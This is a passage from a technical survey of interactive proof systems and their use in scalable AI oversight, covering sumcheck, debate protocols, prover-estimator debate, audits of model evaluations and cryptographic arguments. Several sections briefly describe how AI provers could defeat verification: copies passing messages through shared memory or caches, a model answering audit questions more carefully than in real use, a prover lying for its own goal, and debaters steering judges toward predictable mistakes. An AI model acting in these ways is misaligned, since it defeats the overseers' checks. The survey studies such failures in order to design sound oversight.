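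In the example, one quantifier squared x, which appeared only to the first power in the original polynomial. Dozens of quantifiers could raise the degree so high that the prover's messages would be too long to read. Alexander Shen's solution uses the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. After each quantifier, the protocol replaces the polynomial with one that has the same values on 0s and 1s but no squares, so 1 − x + x² becomes the constant 1. Extra rounds check these replacements. Every message then has degree at most two, so a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most 2/q per round, where q is the size of the field (Liu, 2026, *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems*). The number of rounds grows with the square of the formula's length. A million rounds over a field of 10¹⁸ elements would give a total error of at most 2 × 10⁻¹².

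Interactive proofs also cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can calculate the best prover's chance of success by working through every possible conversation, averaging over the verifier's random questions and taking the prover's best reply each time. It can reuse the same memory for each branch. Hence IP = PSPACE, the theorem behind Fortnow and Vohra's third forecast test.

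### The honest prover's workload

Soundness holds against a prover of any strength, but completeness requires an honest prover that can produce the answers. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* that, for a computation that uses S bits of memory, the prover in the original theorem needs a number of steps exponential in S log S. With S = 1,000, the exponent is around 10,000 before constant factors, so no AI system could serve as the prover, even for a computation that finishes in a second.

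In a doubly efficient proof, the prover's work is polynomial in the time T that the computation takes, and the verifier's work is much less than T. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave the first general construction in 2008. It treats the computation as a circuit with its gates arranged in layers, from the inputs up to the output. The prover states the output, and a sumcheck turns this into a claim about a polynomial that encodes the next layer's values. Each further sumcheck moves the claim down a layer, until it concerns only the inputs, which the verifier can read. If the output was wrong, the final claim about the inputs is almost certainly wrong too.

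The verifier's work is roughly the input length times a polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. This method suits a circuit with a trillion gates in 100 layers well. If a computation had a trillion steps that each depended on the one before, its circuit would need about a trillion layers, and the verifier would save no work.

In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a way to verify long computations that use modest memory. The prover supplies snapshots of the machine's memory at regular intervals, which divide the computation into many short segments. If the final result is wrong, at least one segment must be wrong. But if only one of 1,000 segments is wrong, a verifier that checks ten at random will miss it 99% of the time. The protocol therefore adds conditions that make many segments wrong if any one is, and the verifier then samples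 from those segments.

Chen, Hong and colleagues do this more directly. Their prover first sends checksums of a table of snapshots. If the prover is lying, the true table may conflict with the checksums in many rows, and sampling then finds a conflict. Otherwise, the checksums fit only one nearby false table, and a smaller copy of the same protocol exposes it.

The 2016 protocol covered running times of n to the power (log n)^δ, for some small constant δ. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) extended the range to roughly n to the power √(log n), with a prover whose work is T times a polynomial in n, where T is the computation's running time. In June 2026 Chen, Hong and colleagues reached n to the power log n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For longer computations, their verifier's work is polynomial in the memory used and in 2^√(log T), which is about 80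 for a trillion steps and about 1,000 for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A polynomial-time verifier still cannot use the protocol for every problem in PSPACE, since some take exponentially many steps.

AI models add another complication because they compute with rounded numbers. Earlier proof systems verify that the prover followed a specific rounding procedure exactly. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, instead let the prover show that an output is close to the exact answer. An honest prover passes if its error is at most a threshold Δ₀, and any prover fails with high probability if its error exceeds a larger Δ. Two different polynomials over the complex numbers can be nearly equal at a random point, so a cheating prover could shrink its error slightly in every round. The protocol sets the tolerance of each check by working backwards from the inputs,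 so that an output error above Δ remains detectable. The analysis requires bits of precision roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

### Two quantum messages

Shamir's protocol needs many rounds. According to *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026), an ordinary verifier that exchanges any fixed number of messages with the prover can check only problems in the class AM, for which two messages are enough. Complexity theorists believe AM is much smaller than PSPACE.

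If the verifier has a quantum computer and can exchange quantum messages with the prover, the class of provable claims is still PSPACE, but the conversation can be far shorter. Alexei Kitaev and John Watrous showed in 2000 that three messages are enough, and in November 2026 Liu reduced this to two, a result written as QIP(2) = PSPACE. The verifier prepares pairs of entangled quantum bits, sends the prover one half of each pair, and tests what comes back. Liu's proof converts the rounds of sumcheck into a random process whose output can be made perfectly uniform if the formula is true, but stays some distance from uniform if it is false.

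With 1,000 sumcheck steps, the proof guarantees only a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ that a single run catches a false claim, so the verifier would need quadrillions of runs in parallel. The theorem establishes how many messages are necessary in principle, but it does not make the prover's work easier.

### Several separated provers

A verifier can check far larger claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems with proofs by several such provers. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Most researchers believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

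A simplified version of the protocol shows why separation helps. Suppose the provers claim to have a huge list of 0s and 1s that satisfies a huge set of conditions, each involving three entries. The verifier picks a condition at random and asks one prover for its three entries. She asks the other prover for one of the three, also chosen at random. She accepts if the three entries satisfy the condition and the two provers agree on the entry both were asked for.

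The prover that gets only one question doesn't know which condition the verifier picked, so its answers amount to one fixed list. If every possible list breaks at least 10% of the conditions, this one does too. Whenever the verifier picks a broken condition, the other prover has to change at least one entry to satisfy it, and the verifier has a 1 in 3 chance of comparing that entry. The verifier therefore catches the provers in at least 1 of every 30 rounds on average, and their chance of surviving 200 rounds is at most about 0.1%. The full proof again uses polynomials, to make sure that every list breaks a noticeable share of the conditions when the claim is false.

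If the provers can communicate, the one asked a single question can repeat what the other said, and both pass every time. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) allow provers to share a random string and agree on any strategy in advance, but no prover may see the messages between the verifier and another prover.

Two copies of an AI model could serve as provers that cannot communicate during questioning. They can have the same weights, because the definition already lets provers plan together beforehand. Keeping them apart during questioning is harder, since they might share a memory file, a web tool or a server cache that one could use to pass messages to the other. An evaluator who runs both copies in sealed environments has some reason to assume separation, but one who sends questions to a vendor's service has to trust the vendor, who may want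 the claim to be accepted. Even with perfect separation, honest provers for the hardest problems in NEXP would need exponential time.

### Verifiers with only black-box access

The protocols so far assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that everybody can query but nobody can look inside. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise, which means that it can fail when all parties have access to the same oracle.

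Sumcheck fails at its last step if g contains a black box that accepts only 0s and 1s, because the verifier cannot evaluate g at a point such as (5, 7). A sensible value exists there, but computing it can require the box's answers on all 2ⁿ inputs. According to *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026), Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the proof works again if the verifier may query a low-degree extension of the box, a polynomial version that also accepts inputs such as 5. Software can sometimes provide such an extension, but a human judge cannot, because no question lies "five-sevenths of the way" between two others.

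Fortnow and Sipser had already found in 1988 that some simple claims about black boxes have no interactive proof. Suppose the claim is that a box answers "safe" on all of its billion inputs, and the verifier makes at most 1,000 queries. When the claim is true, an honest prover convinces her, and some input must have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being queried. If the box's answer on that input were changed to "unsafe", the claim would be false, but a cheating prover could respond as the honest one did, and the verifier would accept almost as often. The same argument rules out proofs with several provers who are kept separate.

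A subtler example involves BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer can solve efficiently. BQP lies inside PSPACE, so a single prover can convince an ordinary verifier of the result of any quantum computation if the verifier has a description of the computation. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an oracle for which this is no longer true.

Their problem, Forrelation, asks whether one black-box function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. The Fourier transform measures how strongly a function follows each of a set of simple patterns. With a single query, a quantum computer can distinguish correlated functions from random ones noticeably better than by guessing. For an ordinary verifier making polynomially many queries, the best prover's chance of convincing it differs between the two cases by only an exponentially small amount.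 In *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, Oral and Podder (2026) strengthened the result with a variant that a quantum computer solves with certainty in three queries.

*A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, by Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (April 2026), proved that every problem in BQP has a multi-prover proof relative to every oracle. The provers answer questions about an exponentially large table that describes the quantum computer's state after each step. The table is arranged so that the verifier needs only a few oracle queries to sample likely outcomes and check that neighbouring steps match. Together with the result by Bouland and colleagues, this gave the first oracle that separates IP from MIP. Relative to that oracle, two separated provers can convince a verifier of statements that a single prover cannot. Fortnow had asked for such an oracle in his 1989 thesis, according to Computational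 Complexity.

Bouland and colleagues explain where their argument fails when there are several provers. A single prover sees the whole conversation, so it can choose its best reply one message at a time, but a prover separated from the others has to give the same reply in every conversation that looks the same to it. The verifier exploits this restriction.

These separations show that a proof for all such problems has to use something besides queries, such as the computation's description or a cryptographic assumption, and that giving the prover more computing power cannot make up for the verifier's lack of access. They do not rule out that one prover is useful for checking quantum computers or AI systems.

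*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies this to AI oversight by treating human judgement as the black box. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, is one way around the problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi look for conditions under which one prover is enough. Their main condition is robustness, which means that the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In one version of their protocol, the prover commits to all the judgements, proves that the result follows from them, and lets the verifier compare a random sample with real human answers. If a result depends on 10,000 judgements and ε is 5%, a set of false answers large enough to change the result would get past 40 checks only about 13% of the time. This version is sound only against efficient provers, but they also give versions that are sound against unlimited ones.

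They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway, and that repeating questions or taking majority votes could often provide it. This seems right for random mistakes but not for rare defects. A contract with 10,000 passages is unacceptable if even one gives the company to a stranger, and 40 random checks would find that passage only 0.4% of the time. Asking three people about every passage and taking the majority answer does not help, because the prover then needs to misreport only two of the 30,000 answers.

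### Claims about data and learned models

Many claims about datasets and AI models are about averages, and these are more robust than claims about every case. The verifier of such a claim usually has only samples, so it is limited by data rather than computing time.

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began the study of interactive proofs about data distributions in 2018. Estimating how many different values a distribution takes, or how evenly it spreads over them, normally requires close to N samples when there are N possible values. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) reports that Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed a verifier can confirm such quantities with about √N samples if an untrusted prover helps. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, a verifier would need on the order of 1,000 samples for a million possible values, instead of several hundred thousand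 or more.

Chiesa and Gur also proved that a verifier needs about √N samples to confirm that a distribution is uniform. She already knows what a uniform distribution looks like, so she could simulate the honest prover herself. Any proof that used fewer samples would therefore let her test uniformity alone with fewer samples than that task is known to need.

Confirming that a distribution is far from uniform takes far fewer samples. Canonne and colleagues proved that a constant number is enough, however large N is. The two-ball trick shows why. The verifier flips a coin, sends the prover either a real sample or a random value of her own, and asks which it is. If the statistical distance from uniform is 0.9, a prover who knows the distribution can answer correctly 95% of the time. If the distance is only 0.1, no prover can be right more than 55% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the prover averages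 19 correct answers in the first case and at most 11 in the second.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) examines how much data a verifier needs to confirm that a learned model is nearly as accurate as the best one in some class. The verifier can easily measure the model's accuracy with a fresh test set, but it is harder to rule out that another model in the class would have done much better. The paper shows that checking takes far less data than learning for some classes but as much for another, up to a logarithmic factor, so access to a powerful prover does not always help.

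Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can check claims such as the share of a model's answers that are harmless. To estimate this share to within g, an auditor working alone must grade about 1/g² answers. With the developer's help, she still has to draw about 1/g² samples but only has to grade about 1/g of them. In the simplest protocol, the developer grades every sample and the auditor checks some of the grades. For g = 1%, she would draw about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. To shift the estimated share by one percentage point, the developer would have to misgrade at least 1% of the samples, and 300 random checks would find a misgraded answer about 95% of the time.

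Couteau and colleagues also allow for honest disagreement between graders. If the auditor's and developer's grades differ by κ on average, the protocol works as long as g is greater than 2κ. With graders who disagree on 2% of answers, it can certify only gaps wider than 4 percentage points. They assume that the developer does not change the model during the audit and that the samples come from the distribution that matters. If the model recognises audit questions and answers them more carefully, the certified average will be correct for the audit but will not apply to real use.

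Every proof in this section starts from a precise statement. Sumcheck needs a polynomial, the layered protocol needs a circuit, and an audit needs a rule for grading answers. An AI system could prove that a given program, run on given data, recommends a certain drug. It could not use these methods to prove that the drug is a good choice unless someone first defined "good" as a computation, or at least as a set of questions that people can answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open whether a verifier can check a task that she can neither perform nor describe.

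## Debate and other protocols designed for AI provers

Human judgement is a black box to a proof system, and a single prover cannot convince an efficient verifier of every claim about a black box. Adding a second prover who wants the first to lose can remove this obstacle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way. In their zero-sum game, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

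If the judge is an efficient algorithm and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. As in Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE, the argument starts from a formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…". Alice, who defends the claim, chooses a value for each "there is", and Bob, who attacks it, chooses one for each "for every". The judge then evaluates the formula at the chosen values. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can always win if it is false. Unlike Shamir's proof, this argument uses no polynomials, so it still works if the last step is a question to a person.

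Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that three of the sixteen numbers from 80 to 95 are prime. Only two are prime, 83 and 89.

1. Alice says there is one prime from 80 to 87 and there are two from 88 to 95. The judge checks that 1 + 2 = 3, and Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice says there are two primes from 88 to 91 and none from 92 to 95. Bob disputes the first half.
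3. Alice says that 88 and 89 include one prime, and so do 90 and 91. Bob disputes the second pair.
4. Alice says that 90 is not prime and 91 is. Bob disputes 91.

The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put her extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is false, at least one of the two half-range counts that add up to it must also be false. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred rounds would be enough, and the judge would need only a hundred additions and one primality test.

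The judge can also skip most of the debate. Suppose Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, which come to 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an input of n bits, a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. It also shows that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input.

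These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To pick the false half, Bob must know how many primes each half contains. For numbers below 2ⁿ, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 100, which a data centre could manage, but about 10⁶⁰ for n = 400.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power by breaking an easy question into hard ones. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is really the product of two large, random primes. Bob runs a fast primality test and knows that she is wrong. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that N has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and the square root of N. One of these claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which. If he could always tell, about a thousand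 splits would lead him to the factor. If he guesses, his chance of having picked the false claim every time after ten splits is about 1 in 1,000. Alice does not know where the factor is either, and her lie took almost no computation.

Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after human debaters kept running into it on physics questions. They doubt that factoring itself would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that his failure to find one proves nothing. Bob could give no such explanation for most arguments. Suppose an honest Alice gives a long, correct argument, and Bob says it contains a mistake he cannot locate. To the judge, this debate looks almost the same as one in which Alice is dishonest, because nearly every step she inspects is correct in both. Siding with Alice in such cases means accepting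 obfuscated arguments, while siding with Bob means rejecting every long argument whose conclusion depends on all its steps.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with efficient debaters, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA, which are claims with a written proof that an efficient verifier could check in full using coin flips. This excludes much of what experts know. A doctor may be 90% sure of a diagnosis because of long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could follow.

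### Doubly efficient debate

One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a task that takes T steps, some of which are questions to a person. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the T steps himself. Unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest debater. If Alice argues for a false conclusion, at least one of her steps must be false, and if her argument is correct, Bob has no false step to point to.

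This rule prevents the factoring trick. To argue that N is prime, Alice would have to list the result of dividing N by every candidate factor. For 3127, the list has 54 entries, and Bob would point to the entry for 53, which is a factor. For a 600-digit number, the list would have about 10³⁰⁰ entries, so Alice could never finish it.

The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. The protocol requires the following resources, up to constant factors, where l is the length of a question to a person.

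| | People always give the same answer | People's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's steps | T log T | K² T log T |
| Dishonest debater's steps | no limit | no limit |
| Judge's steps | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Questions to people | a fixed number | K² |

The number K measures how sensitive the task is to human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result can change by at most Kδ. When a step depends on human judgement, Alice states the probability p that a person would say yes. The debaters then jointly draw a random number that neither can bias, and the step counts as a yes if the number is at most p. If Bob thinks p is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts that question to many people. The judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens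 this gap.

With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants. The true requirement is probably far lower, but the theorem does not establish a practical figure.

The condition on K also excludes some of the tasks that matter most. One is checking the contract from the last section, which is unacceptable if even one of its 10,000 passages is bad. Debate works very well here if people always give the same answers, because Bob points to the bad passage. But suppose that people approve each good passage with probability 99.99% instead of 100%. The chance that all 10,000 pass then drops from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least 6,300. With the published constants, the protocol would then require about 800 trillion human answers, while a single person could judge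 every passage by giving 10,000 answers.

In another version, Alice proposes a plan herself and argues for it step by step. This still requires an argument that people could have checked from beginning to end, given enough time, and debaters who can predict human answers accurately.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She wins points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

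Suppose that Alice's claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and that exactly one is false but neither debater can tell which. Bob forecasts that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she cannot expect to profit without knowing something about where the flaw is.

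The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability. For any fixed Alice, a similar series of corrections produces a Bob whose probabilities she cannot distinguish from the truth. Alice's winnings are a test of Bob's probabilities, so against this Bob they stay close to what she would have won from true answers.

The theorem also depends on a measure of stability, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. The theorem has two parts:

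- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing Bob has.
- For any Alice, stable argument or not, some Bob can limit her average earnings to her rate of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a margin η. For questions of length n, Bob's size is at most about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², and he may consult Alice at every step.

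It follows that Alice does best by answering almost all questions correctly if she has to commit to a strategy first, Bob responds nearly as well as he can, and suitable arguments exist for almost all questions.

Stability matters because a dishonest Bob can use the same forecast. If all ten subclaims are true and he says that one of them is false, he is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. His error can shrink tenfold at every level, until the person at the end can barely detect it. The protocol compensates by multiplying the points at stake by ρ at each level down. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, the worst possible value.

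These quantities limit how much effort the theorem can save. Alice's earnings reveal her lies only if η is smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so the bound on Bob's size grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d). The full argument has q^d final subclaims, so the bound grows more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than q. This rules out arguments that need every subclaim. Suppose instead that a conclusion needs support from a majority of 18 studies, and 12 support it. Three of those 12 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If three of the 12 are wrong every time, but which three is random, each is wrong a quarter of the time, so ρ = 4 and ρ² = 16, just below 18. But the factor 2^(3q) is then 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. A trained estimator might need far less, since this is only an upper bound.

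The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

The proof shows that a good Bob exists but does not provide a way to train one, because each correction in the construction uses the true answers. Nobody has shown that most important questions have stable arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unstable argument leads to no answer rather than a false one, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further open problems, including that Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, and that the protocol has lost the counterarguments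 of the 2018 version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Bob's forecast can express that two subclaims tend to fail together, but listing every combination makes his size grow exponentially with q.

### Referees, payments and models that prove their answers

In 2013, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published work on refereed delegation, a more mechanical kind of debate. A client gives the same program to two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If two answers differ, the client asks both servers for a short fingerprint of the program's memory halfway through the run. The disagreement began in the first half if the fingerprints differ, and in the second half if they match. The client keeps halving the disputed part in this way. For a program of a trillion steps, 40 halvings leave a single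 disputed step, which the client carries out herself.

Obfuscated arguments are not a problem for this method, because the honest server has run the whole program and has the result of every step. However, the client needs an exact program, fingerprints that are infeasible to forge, and servers that make different mistakes. If both servers run copies of the same flawed model, they may return the same wrong answer, and no dispute will start.

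A single prover can be enough if it tries to maximize its payment. In 2012 Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced rational proofs, which pay the prover according to a proper scoring rule. Suppose a client wants to know what fraction of a program's 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs produce a yes. The prover announces a fraction p. The client runs the program on one random input, records 1 for yes and 0 for no, and pays 1 minus the squared difference between that result and p. If the true fraction is 30%, announcing 30% earns 0.79 on average and announcing 40% earns 0.78. Announcing the true fraction always earns the most on average, and the client runs the program only once.

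Azar and Micali proved that one message of this kind is enough for any problem that asks how many solutions exist, provided an efficient method can check each solution. But the incentive to be exact can be tiny. A prover whose count is off by one input out of 2¹⁰⁰ loses about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of a unit of payment on average. An AI system with a goal other than the payment could also give up the payment to tell a lie that served that goal.

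Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models in 2024. They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, along with the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. Soundness holds for every input, whatever the model has learned, but completeness holds only on average, so the model may fail to prove a correct answer on unusual inputs.

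Unlike debate, this method does not require an honest opponent. Chen and colleagues, in their work on avoiding debate, object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. The judge in this method does, however, need a sound verification program before training starts, so the method covers only questions that already have a suitable proof system.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

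The debate theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, so they guarantee the conclusion that follows from those answers even if the answers are wrong. A judge who tests 91 only for division by 2, 3 and 5 will call it prime. In the debate about the numbers from 80 to 95, this judge would have ruled for Alice, and Bob could not have prevented it, because every false half contained 91. A liar can win by predicting a single mistake and steering the debate to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors of this kind.

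The stability conditions offer little protection against a judge's consistent errors. In doubly efficient debate, K limits the effect of small changes in the probability of each answer, but a judge who is always wrong about one question changes that probability from 0 to 1. In prover–estimator debate, a conclusion that depends entirely on one subclaim has ρ = 1, the most stable value, yet a single wrong answer reverses it. Training would also teach Bob to predict the judge's mistakes, because the last round scores him against her answers. A rational proof has the same defect if a person supplies the sampled answers, because the forecast that matches people's answers then earns the most. Refereed delegation and self-proving models largely avoid the problem when a machine does the checking, but an error in the program or the verification rule would remain.

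Asking more people helps only if their mistakes are independent. Lu (2026) uses a standard bound in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* to show that if each check is right at least two-thirds of the time, a majority of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is about 0.4% for 101 checks. But if most people wrongly think that 91 is prime, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Lu adds that repeated agreement does not justify trusting an AI judge.

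The same paper shows why a better success rate is poor evidence that a judge can settle harder questions. In an experiment on repairing small programs, feedback from failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the set of problems that the checker could accept did not change.

Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocol for robust tasks can tolerate some systematic error in human judgment. Suppose a result stays correct even if any 5% of the answers behind it are wrong, and people get 2% of them wrong. The prover can then misreport at most 3% without endangering the result. To keep the same chance of catching a prover that exceeds its limit, the judge needs about 68 random checks instead of 40.

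Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a similar allowance for debate. Bob may choose a small fraction ε of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on that fraction of questions. For example, if the questions are whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is prime and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the judge on ten numbers. He can correct a judge who mistakes 91 for a prime, but he can also declare that 89 is not prime and so defeat a correct count of the primes from 80 to 95. No exact count can survive this rule, but a claim that at least 150 of the thousand numbers are prime can, because 168 are and Bob can remove only ten.

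To stop Bob from changing his choice as the debate goes on, Irving would freeze a copy of him at the start and ask it about each question separately. The judge would also test the copy on random questions to check that it does not overrule her too often. But somebody has to decide which questions to draw from. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, yet trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. The judge could sample from the questions that debates reach, but then she would have to know how often people are wrong about those.

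## Cryptographic proofs that hold only against a limited prover

Sumcheck stays sound however much computing power a dishonest prover has. Real provers have limited computing power, and a verifier who relies on that limit can get much shorter proofs. A proof of a few megabytes can convince her that a computer ran for days and produced a stated result. Cryptographers call a proof that relies on this limit an argument, and they call its soundness computational.

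Very short conversations probably cannot prove every NP claim with statistical soundness. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 that if a statistically sound conversation takes only b bits in total, someone could settle the claim without a prover in a number of steps roughly exponential in b. If such conversations could be very short for every NP claim, NP problems would have much faster algorithms than researchers expect.

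### Kilian's construction

Joe Kilian published the first short argument for all NP claims in 1992. It starts from the kind of list used in the multi-prover protocol. If the claim is false, every list breaks a fixed share, say 10%, of the three-entry conditions it has to satisfy. Researchers call this kind of list a probabilistically checkable proof, and anyone who has an NP certificate can efficiently convert it into one.

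A verifier who checked 200 random conditions on a fixed list would accept a false claim with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. But she can't store a list with a trillion entries, and if she asks the prover for entries one at a time, it can invent them to suit each question. The multi-prover protocol uses a second prover to prevent this, while Kilian used a cryptographic hash function instead.

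A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. Many inputs share each value, but nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. The best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, as many as trying every 128-bit seed.

1. The verifier chooses a hash function.
2. The prover writes out the list and hashes every entry. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the prover sends its final value, the root, which is 32 bytes long.
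3. The verifier sends 200 conditions chosen at random.
4. The prover sends the three entries in each condition, with the hashes that connect each entry to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes those connections and accepts if they all lead to the root and all 200 conditions hold.

To open the third entry in a list of eight, the prover sends it with three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first two together, and one for the last four. Each doubling of the list adds one hash, so a list of 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion, needs 40 hashes per opening, or 1,280 bytes. The 600 openings take about 770 kilobytes, while the list would fill 137 gigabytes.

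Cheating is hard because a prover that often passes with a false claim could be used to find two different inputs with the same hash. Somebody who controlled its computer could rewind it to just after it sent the root, ask about different conditions, and repeat this many times. If its answers never conflicted, they would form a single list that satisfies more than 90% of the conditions, and no such list exists. So the prover must sometimes open the same entry as 0 in one run and as 1 in another. Both openings lead to the same root, so at some step between the entry and the root, two different inputs must have the same hash.

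The form of the list matters as much as the hash tree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes less computation. It commits to the ordinary record of a neural network's calculations and opens the values along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12. But if a prover changes one value and calculates everything after it correctly, the record contains only one wrong step, and a few random openings will probably miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof spreads the error over many conditions, but the prover has to do a lot of extra computation to produce the proof.

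### Removing the interaction

Kilian's verifier has to exchange messages with the prover. In 1994 Silvio Micali removed this requirement with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986. The prover hashes the root and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choices, so it has to fix the list before it can learn which conditions will be checked. The argument becomes a single document that anyone can check at any time.

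However, if the conditions would expose a false claim, the prover can change one entry, recompute the root and get new conditions. With 100 conditions, a false claim passes about once in 38,000 attempts. That may be acceptable if the prover gets only one attempt, but a computer could make 38,000 very quickly. Reducing the chance per attempt to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes about 840 conditions and a proof of about 3.2 megabytes. Because the prover can retry, soundness under the Fiat–Shamir method depends on the prover's computing power, even when the original protocol, such as sumcheck, was statistically sound.

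Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query. Real hash functions are short public programs, so the proof does not strictly apply to any of them. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this gap can matter for a standard protocol, the layered proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. According to the summary in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), they found that for every hash function there is a circuit, which depends on that function, for which the non-interactive version accepts a false statement. That paper therefore leaves the Fiat–Shamir step out of its own soundness theorem.

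No hash function is safe for every circuit, but the finding does not show that a circuit chosen for unrelated reasons is unsafe. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the work exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. A tester has more reason to worry if the prover supplies the program as well as the proof. The tester can avoid the problem by choosing the random questions herself, but the resulting proof will convince only her.

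### Proofs of what a neural network computed

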